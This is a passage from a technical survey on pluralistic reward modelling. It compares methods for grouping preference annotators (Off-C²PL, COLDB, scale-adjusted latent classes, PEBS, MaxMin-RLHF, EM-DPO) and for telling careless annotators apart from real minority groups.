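Computation is probably the main obstacle. To decide whether to put an annotator in a new group, the sampler needs the probability of their choices averaged over the prior on reward functions. In the ranking model of Zuccato and colleagues, this average is 1 divided by the number of possible rankings. The Bradley-Terry model has no such formula, even for linear rewards. Miller and Harrison describe a technique that tries randomly drawn parameters for the new group instead. But a neural network with random weights would hardly ever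 predict an annotator's choices well, so the sampler could take extremely long to create a group that the data support.

The sampler must also update each group's reward function whenever its membership changes. Arora and colleagues considered combining a Dirichlet process with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established method for inferring one reward function from demonstrations. They rejected the straightforward version because it would have to solve for the rewards again after every update to the groups. Instead, they combined grouping and reward learning in one optimization problem, with a term that favours a small number of groups. For language models, 10,000 rounds of sampling with three groups would require 30,000 reward updates. If each update took 15 minutes on eight H100 processors, as the DPO runs of Chidambaram and colleagues did, sampling would take about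 312 days.

As with held-out testing, the developer can avoid much of this computation by using linear rewards on a frozen language model's features, and training full reward models only for groups that appear consistently in the co-clustering matrix and improve predictions for held-out annotators. This may still be slow, because a sampler that moves one annotator at a time has difficulty dividing a large group. Miller and Harrison recommend samplers that can split or merge whole groups in a single step, especially for models with an explicit prior on K, where the tiny groups that form partway through a gradual split are improbable.

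## Grouping annotators by a similarity threshold

The methods described so far either compare several values of K or put a prior on it. A developer can also avoid choosing K by estimating each annotator's preferences separately and pooling the data of annotators whose estimates differ by less than a threshold. The number of groups then depends on the threshold. Off-C²PL, the algorithm in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, groups annotators this way using a fixed dataset of comparisons.

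### How Off-C²PL links annotators

The algorithm uses other people's comparisons to help choose good responses for one target annotator. It assumes that rewards are linear, meaning that an annotator's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features. The annotator's preference vector θ contains the weights. Both θ and each response's feature vector have length at most 1, so an annotator's rewards for two responses differ by at most 2.

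1. Fit a preference vector to each annotator's own comparisons by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on large weights.
2. Compute an error bound for each annotator, called a width. With high probability, annotator u's true vector lies within wᵤ of the estimate θ̂ᵤ.
3. Start with no links. Link annotators u and v if ‖θ̂ᵤ − θ̂ᵥ‖ < γ̂ − α(wᵤ + wᵥ), where γ̂ is the threshold and α is a safety factor of at least 1.
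4. Pool the target's comparisons with those of everyone directly linked to the target, and fit a new preference vector to the pool.
5. Choose the policy (the rule for picking responses) with the highest cautious score. This is its estimated average reward minus a penalty for relying on features that the pooled data cover poorly.

Step 3 subtracts the widths to avoid linking annotators whose true vectors are too far apart. If γ̂ is 0.5, α is 1 and both widths are 0.1, two annotators are linked only if their estimates are less than 0.3 apart. Estimation errors can add at most 0.2 to that distance, so the true vectors are less than 0.5 apart. Step 5 would choose a policy with an estimated reward of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1 over one with an estimated reward of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.4.

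Because step 4 uses only direct links, the pools can overlap. Suppose Ana is linked to Ben and Ben is linked to Cho, but Ana is not linked to Cho. Ana's model uses her data and Ben's, while Ben's model uses data from all three. The method therefore never divides the annotators into K groups, and it can produce as many reward models as there are annotators. A team that can validate only five models would have to merge some of them.

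### How much data a link requires

The width is

wᵤ = [√(λκ) + 2√(d log(1 + 4κNᵤ/(λd)) + 2 log(2U/δ))] / (κ√sᵤ),

where d is the number of features, Nᵤ the number of comparisons by annotator u, U the number of annotators, δ the accepted chance of error and λ the strength of the penalty in step 1. The constant κ, about 0.105, is the slope of σ at a reward gap of 2, where a choice reveals least about the size of the gap.

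The important quantity is sᵤ, which measures how much the annotator's comparisons reveal about the combination of features they cover worst. (It is the smallest eigenvalue of (λ/κ)I + Σzzᵀ, where z is the difference between two responses' features.) An annotator who has judged only pairs of equally long responses, even 1,000 of them, has revealed nothing about their preference for length, so sᵤ is small and the width is large. Earlier methods of this kind assumed that everyone's data covered all the features. Off-C²PL does not assume this, and it leaves annotators with a gap in their data unlinked.

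The formula is far too strict to use as written. Suppose 500 annotators judge responses with 50 features, the pairs cover all the features evenly, the squared length of z averages 2, λ is 1 and δ is 5%. Each annotator would have to make about 23 million comparisons to get each width down to 0.5, even though the typical error of the estimate falls to 0.5 after about 20,000.

If an annotator has made fewer comparisons than there are features, some combination of features is completely uncovered. The width is then at least 7.2 for any λ the proof allows, although two preference vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. No meaningful threshold would link such an annotator to anyone. In practice, a developer has to shrink the widths, reduce the number of features, or both.

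The rule also gives the least help to annotators with few comparisons, who need it most. An annotator with five comparisons has a wide error bound and so stays ungrouped, with a reward model fitted to only those five choices. A mixture model can compute responsibilities from the same five choices, so the annotator benefits immediately from the groups' reward models.

### The threshold in place of K

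Suppose the preferences of three groups of annotators differ only in the weight they give to brevity, which is 0, 0.4 or 1. Each annotator has a width of 0.1, the estimates happen to be exactly right, and α is 1. The threshold then determines which annotators share data.

| Threshold γ̂ | Who shares data |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 or less | Nobody, not even annotators with identical preferences |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.6 | Members of the same group |
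| Above 0.6, up to 0.8 | The groups at 0 and 0.4 with each other; the group at 1 only among themselves |
| Above 0.8, up to 1.2 | The group at 0.4 with everyone; the groups at 0 and 1 not with each other |
| Above 1.2 | Everyone |

A low threshold works like setting K to the number of annotators, and a high one works like K = 1. Let γ be the smallest distance between the preference vectors of two different groups, here 0.4. With high probability, Off-C²PL links no annotators from different groups if the threshold is at most γ. But if the widths were 0.3 instead of 0.1, even identical annotators would need a threshold above 0.6 to be linked, so a threshold of 0.4 or less would link no one.

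The paper's main theorem bounds the target annotator's loss, meaning the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the chosen one. Up to constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

√d (1 + γ̂√N_diff) / √s_pool,

where N_diff is the number of pooled comparisons that come from annotators with different preferences, and s_pool is the counterpart of sᵤ for the pooled data. The 1 in the numerator stands for noise and the other term for bias. More comparisons from people with the same preferences raise s_pool and lower the bound. More comparisons from people with different preferences raise the numerator as well. With γ̂ at or below γ, N_diff is zero and only noise remains.

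The theorem also applies when the members of a group differ slightly. Each annotator then counts as a separate group, so any pooling adds some bias but can still reduce the total error. The paper recommends a fairly small γ̂ in this case.

### Setting the threshold when the gap is unknown

If γ is known, setting γ̂ equal to it gives the largest pools possible without bias. γ is usually unknown, and for that case the paper adopts two rules from *Offline Clustering of Linear Bandits* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studies the same problem with numerical ratings instead of comparisons.

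Both rules set a separate threshold for each target annotator. For every other annotator, the developer subtracts the combined widths from the estimated distance to the target, which gives a lower bound on the true distance. Any annotator whose lower bound is above zero almost certainly has different preferences from the target. The low rule sets γ̂ to the smallest of these positive lower bounds. The high rule sets γ̂ to the smallest upper bound among the same annotators, where the upper bound is the estimated distance plus the combined widths.

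For example, three annotators are at estimated distances of 0.15, 0.5 and 0.9 from the target, each with a combined width of 0.2. The lower bounds are −0.05, 0.3 and 0.7, so the last two annotators clearly differ from the target. The low rule gives γ̂ = 0.3, which requires estimates less than 0.1 apart and links nobody. The high rule gives γ̂ = 0.7, which requires estimates less than 0.5 apart and links the nearest annotator. Neither rule can link the target to an annotator who clearly differs, because γ̂ is never larger than that annotator's upper bound, so any bias comes from annotators who do not clearly differ from the target.

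If no lower bound is above zero, both rules set γ̂ to zero and use only the target's own data. The stated reason is that the data are too scarce to reveal any groups. This also happens when all annotators want the same things, however much data they provide, because the lower bounds then correctly stay at or below zero. Everyone then gets an individual model, even though one pooled model would be best. A developer who uses either rule should therefore also fit the pooled model and compare it with the individual models on held-out choices.

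Liu and colleagues simulated numerical ratings from 1,000 users in ten groups, with 30,000 data points in total, to measure how much the loss increases when the right threshold is unknown. The loss was 1.50 times that of the best possible γ̂ with the cautious, low estimate, 1.22 times with the high estimate, and 5.90 times with DBSCAN, a standard method that looks for dense clusters of points. Estimating the threshold from data can evidently work, at least when clear groups exist.

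### Tests on simulated users and Reddit annotators

The tests of Off-C²PL used 40 users and 100 to 1,000 comparisons from each. In the simulation, the users belonged to eight groups, with small differences within each group, and responses had 768 features. The real data were the Reddit TL;DR comparisons, where 42 of 76 annotators had made more than 1,000 comparisons each. The researchers sampled 1,000 from each of those 42. The table gives the reported reduction in loss relative to each alternative.

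| Alternative to Off-C²PL | Reduction, simulated users | Reduction, Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K-means | 88.1% | 61.47% |
| DBSCAN | 89.1% | 80.07% |
| One pooled model | 95.1% | 82.8% |
| Pooling with the nearest neighbours | 89.2% | 87.1% |
| A separate model for each user | 3.39% | 86.2% |

The comparison with K-means gives little evidence about whether a threshold is better than a well-chosen K. The researchers set K to the square root of the number of users, about 6.3 for 40 users, but the simulation had eight groups, so K-means had to merge some of them. Testing several values of K on held-out data would have made a fairer baseline.

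On the simulated data, Off-C²PL was only 3.39% better than fitting a separate model for each user. That figure probably reflects the larger samples, since the paper describes separate models as clearly worse with few comparisons and competitive once they used more than 80% of the data. The PREC tests showed the same pattern.

The Reddit figures look stronger, with a loss close to zero at about 400 comparisons per annotator. But nobody knows the best policy for a real annotator, so the researchers measured the loss against a policy fitted to the full dataset. A small loss therefore means that the method came close to that policy with less data. Showing that it predicts new choices better would have required a test on held-out comparisons.

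The experiments also barely test the error bounds. Every user supplied the same number of comparisons, and with fewer than 768 of them, every user's comparisons leave some combination of features uncovered. The formula then gives every user an error bound of the same width, so step 3 reduces to a cut-off on the distance between estimates. The widths should matter most in datasets where some people contribute far more than others. The full Reddit data, with between 2 and more than 18,000 prompts per person, would have been a good test.

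In both datasets, the loss was lowest at intermediate values of γ̂. The paper's description of this test swaps the effects of small and large values. Under its linking rule, small values keep similar users apart and large values merge unlike users. Reducing the Reddit features from 768 to as few as 100 had no noticeable effect on the loss. Using fewer features could therefore help narrow the widths, because 1,000 comparisons can cover 100 features much better than 768. An extension of the method, which picks extra comparisons for the target on poorly covered features, reduced the loss on Reddit by a further 57.5% relative to picking them at random.

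### Starting with everyone linked

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits*, take the opposite approach. Their algorithm, COLDB, starts with a link between every pair of users and cuts links as evidence arrives. It is designed for a live system that chooses which two items to show each user:

1. When a user arrives, find everyone connected to that user through any chain of links, and fit one preference vector to all their data.
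2. Show the item with the highest estimated reward, together with another that has a high estimated reward but whose comparison with the first is still uncertain.
3. Record the choice and update the estimate of that user's own preferences.
4. Cut the link between this user and any other if their individual estimates differ by more than the sum of their error bounds.

COLDB needs neither K nor γ̂. It starts with one group and can only add more. If all users have the same preferences, they stay in one group, whereas the threshold rules above get this case wrong.

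The guarantee requires that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards, that different groups' vectors are at least γ apart, that users arrive uniformly at random, and that the available items vary in every feature. Performance is measured by regret, the total reward lost by showing items other than the best one. After T rounds with U users in K groups, the expected regret is at most of order

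U [d/(κ²cγ²) + 1/c²] log T + (d/κ)√(KT),

where c measures how well the items cover the features. The first term is the cost of finding the groups, which quadruples (apart from the 1/c² part) when the gap between groups halves. The second is the cost of learning their preferences, and it eventually dominates. Learning about each user separately would replace √(KT) with √(UT), so with 200 users in five groups, sharing data reduces this term by a factor of 6.3.

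In tests with 200 users, COLDB had much lower regret than separate learning, both in simulations with two or five groups and on MovieLens data arranged into five groups. Wang and colleagues did not compare it with a single pooled model or another way of grouping users. They also extended the method to neural networks, but their guarantee for very wide networks assumes that any two groups' rewards differ by at least a fixed amount on every item. This is unlikely to hold for annotators, who agree about many responses.

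Grouping users by chains of links makes small groups hard to separate. If 10 of the 200 users differ from the rest, 1,900 links run between the two groups, and a single remaining link keeps them together. Chains can also join people with very different preferences. If users' weights on brevity are spread evenly from 0 to 1, close neighbours stay linked long after the data distinguish the users at the two ends, so everyone still shares one model. Off-C²PL avoids this by pooling each user's data only with that of direct neighbours.

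Liu and colleagues tested both starting points on fixed datasets of numerical ratings. When data were scarce, starting with no links gave 32% to 59% lower loss than starting with all of them, depending on the dataset and the rule for γ̂. With about 100 ratings per user for learning, the two did equally well on the simulated data. The proof for the version that cuts links requires far more data, at least 2.2 million ratings per user with 1,000 users, 20 features, a gap of 1 and δ = 5%.

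### Tuned constants in a related clustering problem

If the constants in the proofs are too strict, a developer has to replace them, and the result can depend on the replacements. *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains* (Lee, Jedra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. It groups sequences by the Markov chain that produced them, much as a developer groups annotators by the reward function behind their choices. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, as when the genre of a listener's next song depends only on the genre of the current song.

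When K is unknown, the algorithm describes each sequence by how often it moves between each pair of states and discards patterns weaker than a cut-off. It then finds the sequence with the most others nearby, groups it with them, removes the group and repeats. It stops when the largest remaining group is too small, and assigns the leftover sequences to the nearest group. The number of groups therefore depends on the minimum group size and on the noise cut-off, which also determines how close sequences must be to count as nearby. The proof uses a constant of 64 in the cut-off and 32 in the minimum group size.

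Lee and colleagues tested this version on 100 simulated sequences from three chains, using much smaller constants. With 0.001 in place of 64, the algorithm found the groups from sequences of a few hundred steps. With 0.01, it needed much longer sequences to succeed reliably, and with 0.1 it still failed at 20,000 steps. The version given K = 3 grouped every sequence correctly. The minimum group size mattered less within the range they tried, but the original constant of 32 could not have worked, because with δ = 5% it would require more than 180 members in a group and there were only 100 sequences.

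The researchers could tell that 0.001 worked because they knew the true groups. A developer with real annotators doesn't know them, so adjusting the constant until the groups look reasonable amounts to choosing K by eye. It is safer to tune γ̂ and a multiplier on the widths together, picking the combination with the lowest log loss on comparisons held out from each annotator. When testing on new annotators, a few calibration choices are too few to link anyone, but the developer can use them to weight the existing pooled models, as in a mixture.

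## Telling a small group from careless annotators

Mixture models and similarity thresholds separate annotators whose choices differ, but people with the same preferences can make different choices. A small group may be a real minority, or it may consist of people who clicked at random, misunderstood the task, or applied the same preferences as everyone else less consistently. A developer who mistakes carelessness for a preference trains a reward model on noise, while dismissing a real minority as careless excludes the people grouping was meant to help.

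### Groups without different values

Annotators who click at random choose each response half the time, so a mixture model can put them in a group that gives every response the same reward. Annotators with position bias tend to pick, say, the response on the left. Their choices also look random if the developer shuffles the order, but if one model's responses always appear on the left, these annotators seem to prefer that model.

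Annotators who misread the instructions can produce a more convincing false group. Someone who thinks the task is to flag the worse response appears to have the opposite rewards from everyone else, and answers just as consistently. Subtler misunderstandings are probably more common. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They argue that the developer should then improve the instructions instead of personalizing the model. Misunderstandings and real preferences are hard to separate, though, because a person who reads "helpful" as "supportive" may also want supportive answers.

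### The same preferences, expressed less consistently

Suppose 400 of 500 annotators see a reward gap of 1.39 on every pair, so they choose the better response 80% of the time. The other 100 have the same rewards multiplied by 0.3, so they rank all responses in the same order as the majority, but their gap is 0.42 and they choose the better response 60% of the time.

With 20 comparisons per annotator, fitting two groups instead of one raises the log-likelihood by about 43. If each group has a single reward gap to estimate, BIC requires a gain of only 6 and selects two groups. If each group has 50 reward coefficients, BIC requires a gain of 158 and selects one group. With 5,000 annotators, the gain rises to about 430 and the required gain to 217, so BIC selects two groups even with 50 coefficients.

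Careless annotators can be mistaken for a group with different preferences even when models are compared on held-out data. On new choices by the less consistent annotators, the majority's reward model has a log loss of 0.774, worse than the 0.693 from giving both options equal probability, because it is overconfident about these choices. A separate model for these annotators would have a log loss of 0.672. Adding the group therefore improves prediction, so a developer who looks only at log loss will keep it.

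### A parameter for consistency

The remedy is to give each annotator, or each class of annotators, a consistency parameter s:

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(s × (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

An s of 1 gives the usual Bradley-Terry model, 0.3 gives the less consistent annotators above, and 0 gives random clicking. The developer can estimate only the product of s and the rewards from the choices, so one value has to be fixed, for example by setting the majority's s to 1. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* derives the same relationship from random errors. If one person's errors are larger, all of that person's estimated preference weights shrink in proportion.

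In the example with 5,000 annotators, a second consistency level adds two parameters, its value of s and its share of the population. It achieves nearly the same gain as a second group, about 430, but its BIC penalty is 8.5 instead of 217. The model with one set of rewards and two consistency levels therefore has the better BIC.

Health economists use this idea in scale-adjusted latent-class models, which have K taste classes and a separate set of scale classes. Anyone in a taste class can belong to any scale class. If membership of the two is independent, the likelihood of annotator i's choices is

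Lᵢ = Σₖ Σₛ ηₖ πₛ Πⱼ pₖₛ(i, j),

where πₛ is the share of scale class s and pₖₛ uses the rewards of taste class k multiplied by that scale class's consistency. Three taste classes and two scale classes, with 50 coefficients per taste class, need 154 parameters. Six unrelated groups would need 305.

*Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument. Estimation of a UK General Population Tariff* warns that ordinary latent-class models can confuse differences in preferences with differences in error variance. Information about how people answered can help separate the two. A Dutch study of health choices, *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, predicts scale class partly from whether a person passed a check question with a dominant option. *Guidance or Misdirection?* also records response times and comprehension scores. A developer could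 collect all three measures from annotators at little cost.

A single multiplier doesn't describe every kind of carelessness. Someone with weak preferences should still get easy comparisons right, while someone who often doesn't read the responses will get easy ones wrong too. The table compares annotators who are equally inconsistent when the majority's reward gap is 1.39.

| Majority's reward gap | Majority chooses the better response | Rewards multiplied by 0.3 | Clicks at random two times in three |
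| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.39 | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 95% | 71% | 65% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 86% | 67% |

A few very easy comparisons can therefore distinguish weak preferences from inattention, which close comparisons cannot do.

### Models of annotator reliability

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic model of annotator reliability in 1979. It assumes that each item has one true label and that each annotator has their own error rates. The EM algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and the error rates.

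Using a model that assumes each pair has one true label is risky when annotators' values differ. If a minority member sides with the majority on only 20% of contested pairs, the model estimates that person's accuracy at 20%. It then counts their vote for one response as evidence for the other.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, adapt the idea to chatbot users who occasionally choose between responses from two different models. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's response at some rate μ. A user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, chooses that response with probability ½ + η(μ − ½). The developer uses EM to estimate how η varies across users, then drops those who seem least attentive.

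Choices alone cannot separate η from μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive (η = 1) with μ = 0.6, or much less attentive (η = 0.2) with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few dozen comparisons labelled by experts.

In a test with 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each, dropping the least attentive fifth raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point by 1 to 6 percentage points across four settings. When both responses came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and filtering had no effect, because attentive and careless users both split their choices evenly.

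All the simulated users shared one reward model, so the tests contained no minority that the filter could remove by mistake. A real user who preferred the weaker model's shorter answers would look completely inattentive. Cai and Li recognize that μ can differ between users and suggest clustering the users first, but the developer then has to choose K before finding out who is careless.

### PEBS: shrinking each rater towards the population

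*PEBS* corrects for the way each person uses a rating scale, without forming groups or discarding anyone. It takes a finished reward model and a set of ratings from 0 to 100, and fits a line for each rater:

score = α × reward + β + error.

The slope α is the number of points by which the rater's score rises per unit of reward, and the offset β is the rater's baseline. With few ratings, both estimates are noisy, so *PEBS* moves them towards the population average:

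α_shrunk = ω α_own + (1 − ω) α_population, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true slopes across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate, which falls as the rater gives more ratings. The offset has its own τ² and V. Suppose the offset estimated from a PRISM rater's own ratings is 20 points above average. With the variances reported for PRISM, the method shrinks this to about 11 points above average if the rater gave six ratings, and 18 if the rater gave 50.

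The main test used 1,394 PRISM raters and held out some of each person's ratings. The root mean squared prediction error was 25.52 points with one line for everybody, 23.73 with a separate line for each rater and 23.33 with shrinkage. Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.58% compared with one line, and by 5.88% when the test held out whole conversations.

Shrinking offsets alone lowered the error by 7.46%, and adding slopes lowered it by about one more percentage point. An offset cancels out when one person compares two responses, so a developer with only pairwise choices can use just the slope, which has the same function as s above.

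A positive slope never reverses a ranking, so *PEBS* cannot represent opposite tastes. It predicted the preferred response 68.3% of the time, with or without personal lines. After shrinkage, only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope. This suggests that few PRISM raters disagreed with the average rater on everything, although shrinkage itself pulls slopes upwards. A group that disagreed with the majority on only a few topics would still have positive slopes. P-GenRM, which assigns users to learned prototypes, reduced the error by 8.13% in the whole-conversation test, so raters may differ in more than how they use the scale.

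Shrinkage lowered the error for 71.9% of raters and raised it for 28.1%. It did worse than the population line for people with about three ratings, and *PEBS* recommends using it only for people with at least five. Shrinkage moves people with few ratings furthest towards the average, which is a problem if under-represented populations supply few ratings, so *PEBS* recommends auditing minority raters separately. PREC's leaky update carries a similar risk for very small groups.

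### What happened when researchers filtered inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who gave different scores to the same or nearly the same content. They used two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

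The median PRISM annotator was reportedly inconsistent on 56% of pairs with similar prompts. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include pairs of different responses to the same prompt, which a careful person would also score differently.

PluriHarms identified three pairs of prompts as equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator scored a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Some of this inconsistency may reflect real differences in meaning, since annotators also scored the reworded version 15 points lower on average.

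Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the harm prompts into themes and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, relative to a baseline for that person. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The shift shows that the filter did more than remove random noise, but not that the filtered labels are better. Ratings within a theme can also vary because an annotator distinguishes carefully between mild and severe requests. If permissive annotators do this more often, the filter removes a point of view along with the careless answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained almost none of the inconsistency, which is somewhat reassuring. They leave open whether filtering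 improves reward models.

### How to filter without removing a minority

The riskiest filters drop annotators who often disagree with the majority on contested questions. On those questions, a minority member with firm views agrees with the majority less often than someone clicking at random. If majority members choose their favoured response 80% of the time and minority members choose that same response 20% of the time, dropping everyone below 40% agreement removes most of the minority and keeps most of the random clickers.

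A minimum group size is no safer. A developer who discards groups with fewer than 10% of annotators will discard a real 5% minority, however consistently its members answer. Recruiting more annotators does not help, because the minority's share stays the same.

Attention checks work better when the correct answer doesn't depend on the annotator's values. In PRISM, some responses repeated the user's message word for word, and Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who scored one of them 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. If attentive people in every group answer such checks correctly 90% of the time, dropping everyone who gets fewer than 14 out of 20 right removes 94% of random clickers and only 0.2% of attentive people in each group. Popular preferences are a poor substitute because a 5% minority may strongly dislike a response that 86% of annotators choose.

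### Checks that separate the cases

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists even among annotators who pass attention checks. Several other checks can show why a small group's choices differ.

| Source of the group | Agreement when the same question is repeated | Rewards compared with the majority's | In a second sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random clicking | About 50% | Close to zero | Clickers usually reappear |
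| Position bias | High, but low if the order is swapped | Depend on the layout | Reappears if the layout stays the same |
| Misread instructions | High | Often reversed on everything | Disappears if the instructions improve |
| Same values, less consistent | Lower than the majority's | Same order, smaller gaps | Usually reappears |
| Real minority | Similar to the majority's | Reversed on some topics, shared on others | Reappears with similar rewards |

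Repeated questions measure a group's consistency more reliably than an individual's. Someone who chooses a response 80% of the time gives the same answer both times in 68% of repeats, compared with 52% for someone who chooses it 60% of the time. Ten repeats from one person are too few to distinguish these rates. Ten from each of 25 group members give 250 repeats and a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is easily enough. Spacing the repeats far apart limits the effect of memory.

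To tell reversed preferences from weaker ones, the developer can multiply the majority model's rewards by a single number fitted to the small group's choices. A multiplier near 0.3 suggests the same preferences with less consistency, one near zero suggests random clicking or unrelated tastes, and a negative one suggests reversal. The developer then compares this scaled model with the group's own reward model on new prompts. In the earlier example, the group's own model would have to beat the scaled model's log loss of 0.672 rather than the unscaled model's 0.774.

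A minority that disagrees about only a few things can look careless when judged by the multiplier. Suppose its members share the majority's 90% preference on nine pairs out of ten and reverse its 80% preference on the tenth. The multiplier would be about 0.8, which looks like slight carelessness. The developer should therefore fit the multiplier separately for each topic, and check whether group members agree with one another on new prompts in the topics where they differ from the majority.

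Replication in a second sample rules out groups that arose by chance, but careless people turn up in every sample too, and a small real group may be missing from one. Going back to the suspected members is often more informative, and 30 new comparisons from each of 25 people is only 750 comparisons. (Testing the stability of a whole clustering is a different check, because it covers all the groups at once.)

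### Training for the worst-off group

The mistake matters most when the developer trains one language model to protect the group it serves worst. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al.) first fits K reward models. At each training step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current language model and updates that model to raise the group's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

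A careless group can make this process serve the majority instead of the minorities it is designed to protect. Suppose the average reward is 2.0 for the majority and 1.0 for a real minority. A third, careless group has the majority's rewards multiplied by 0.3, so its average is 0.6. The algorithm trains for the careless group because its average is the lowest, but that group's reward rises only when the majority's does. The algorithm does not train for the minority until the majority's average reaches about 3.3 or the minority's falls below the careless group's.

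A group of annotators who click at random can cause a different problem. If the group's reward model has overfitted, the algorithm optimises for whatever features their clicks happened to favour, even though no response would please them more than another.

The result also depends on where each group's reward scale starts, which preference comparisons don't determine. Adding 2 to all of one group's rewards changes no predicted choice but may change which group counts as worst off. The developer has to put the groups' rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

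If K is too small, the opposite problem occurs, because the rule protects only the groups it is given. In the earlier example with three groups and K = 2, the smallest group's true reward gap is −2.2, but the gap in its shared model is about −0.3. The algorithm would therefore treat a response that this group strongly dislikes as almost acceptable.

### Evidence for max-min training

Chakraborty and colleagues first test a single reward model on two groups of simulated annotators. When the groups were equal in size, the model's accuracy was 66.8% for one and 70.4% for the other. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority.

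They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Tulu2 model on three pairs of groups with contrasting preferences. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's standards, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
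| Second | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF's gains over the ten-to-one models are large for the minority, but the comparison seems to favour it because its reward models were trained on equal groups. Compared with a single reward model trained on equal groups, most gains are only 1 to 3 percentage points, and the evaluation used just 50 prompts. The experiment also set K to two, the true number of groups, so it doesn't test how an extra or missing group would affect the results.

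### Min-max regret in EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues use regret instead of reward. A group's regret is the average reward it would get from its own best language model minus the reward it gets from the shared one. Their algorithm starts with equal weights on the K groups and trains the shared model with DPO on everyone's data, weighted by group. After each round, it gives more weight to groups with higher regret.

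With regret, it doesn't matter where each group's reward scale starts, because adding a constant to the rewards changes both terms equally. But regret still depends on the size of the reward gaps, which tend to be smaller when annotators are less consistent. A group with the majority's rewards multiplied by 0.3 has roughly 0.3 times the regret, so it seldom determines the outcome. Exaggerated rewards are the danger. If overfitting makes a tiny group's reward gaps three times too large, its regret is also inflated and may dominate training.

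The next table gives the highest regret of any group in their experiments.

| Data | Min-max regret training | One ordinary DPO model | Equal mix of the K models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion polls from four countries | 1.73 | 3.18 | 3.54 |
| Three simulated personalities | 3.44 | 4.14 | 6.26 |

Min-max training cut the highest regret by 46% relative to ordinary DPO on the polls and by 17% on the personalities. But these regrets are for the groups that EM-DPO inferred, measured against those groups' own models. With K = 4 and three personalities, at least one inferred group doesn't correspond to a distinct personality. The figure of 3.44 is for one of the four inferred groups, so it may not describe how the worst-served personality fared.

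Highest regret is also unsuitable for choosing K, because merging a dissatisfied minority into a larger group can lower it, while adding a group to an existing set never can. A developer should compare values of K by how well the final language model serves the same held-out people, including members of any small group that might just be careless annotators. Until repeated questions and new prompts settle whether the group is real, the developer can leave it out of the worst-off rule and track its members' results separately.

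## Models that replace separate groups with mixtures of shared rewards

If annotators' preferences vary continuously, there is no true number of groups, but a mixture model still sorts annotators into groups. Several recent methods drop the groups and build rewards from weighted combinations of a few shared components.

### Why the best K can keep growing

Suppose annotators' weights on brevity are spread evenly from −1 to 1. A developer divides this range into K equal intervals and gives everyone in an interval its average weight. The mean squared error from this rounding is 1/(3K²), which is 0.083 with two groups and 0.021 with four, and never reaches zero. Estimation error, however, grows with K because each group has fewer annotators. If a weight estimated from one annotator's comparisons has variance 1, and N annotators are split evenly among the groups, each group's estimate has variance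 K/N. The total error, 1/(3K²) + K/N, is lowest when K³ = 2N/3, so the best K is 4 with 96 annotators, 8 with 768 and 16 with 6,144.

This calculation assumes that the developer knows which interval each annotator belongs to. If the developer has to infer it, the best K grows more slowly unless each annotator also makes more comparisons.

Chidambaram and colleagues argue that discrete types are easier to interpret and fit. This argument is strong when annotators differ in one main way. In the brevity example, four groups remove 94% of the variance in annotators' weights, and a team can name and test four models. The argument is weaker when annotators differ in several independent ways. With five independent weights like the one on brevity, splitting annotators into two groups by one weight removes only 15% of the total variance, and splitting them into high and low on every weight takes 2⁵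 = 32 groups.

### Weighted sums of shared rewards

The alternative gives each annotator i a personal combination of K shared reward functions:

rᵢ(x, y) = Σₖ wᵢₖ φₖ(x, y).

Everyone's comparisons help train the components φₖ, and each annotator's own comparisons determine their weights wᵢₖ. The model implies a table of reward gaps, with a row for each annotator and a column for each pair of responses. The model is called low-rank because this table is the product of a table of weights and a table of component gaps, so its rank is at most K. For 84 annotators and 100 pairs, eight components replace 8,400 separate gaps with 8 × (84 + 100) = 1,472 numbers.

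Hard grouping is the special case in which each annotator has weight 1 on one component and 0 on the rest, so rᵢ = φₖ for everyone in group k. With K = 1 and positive weights, the formula reduces to one shared reward with a consistency parameter for each annotator.

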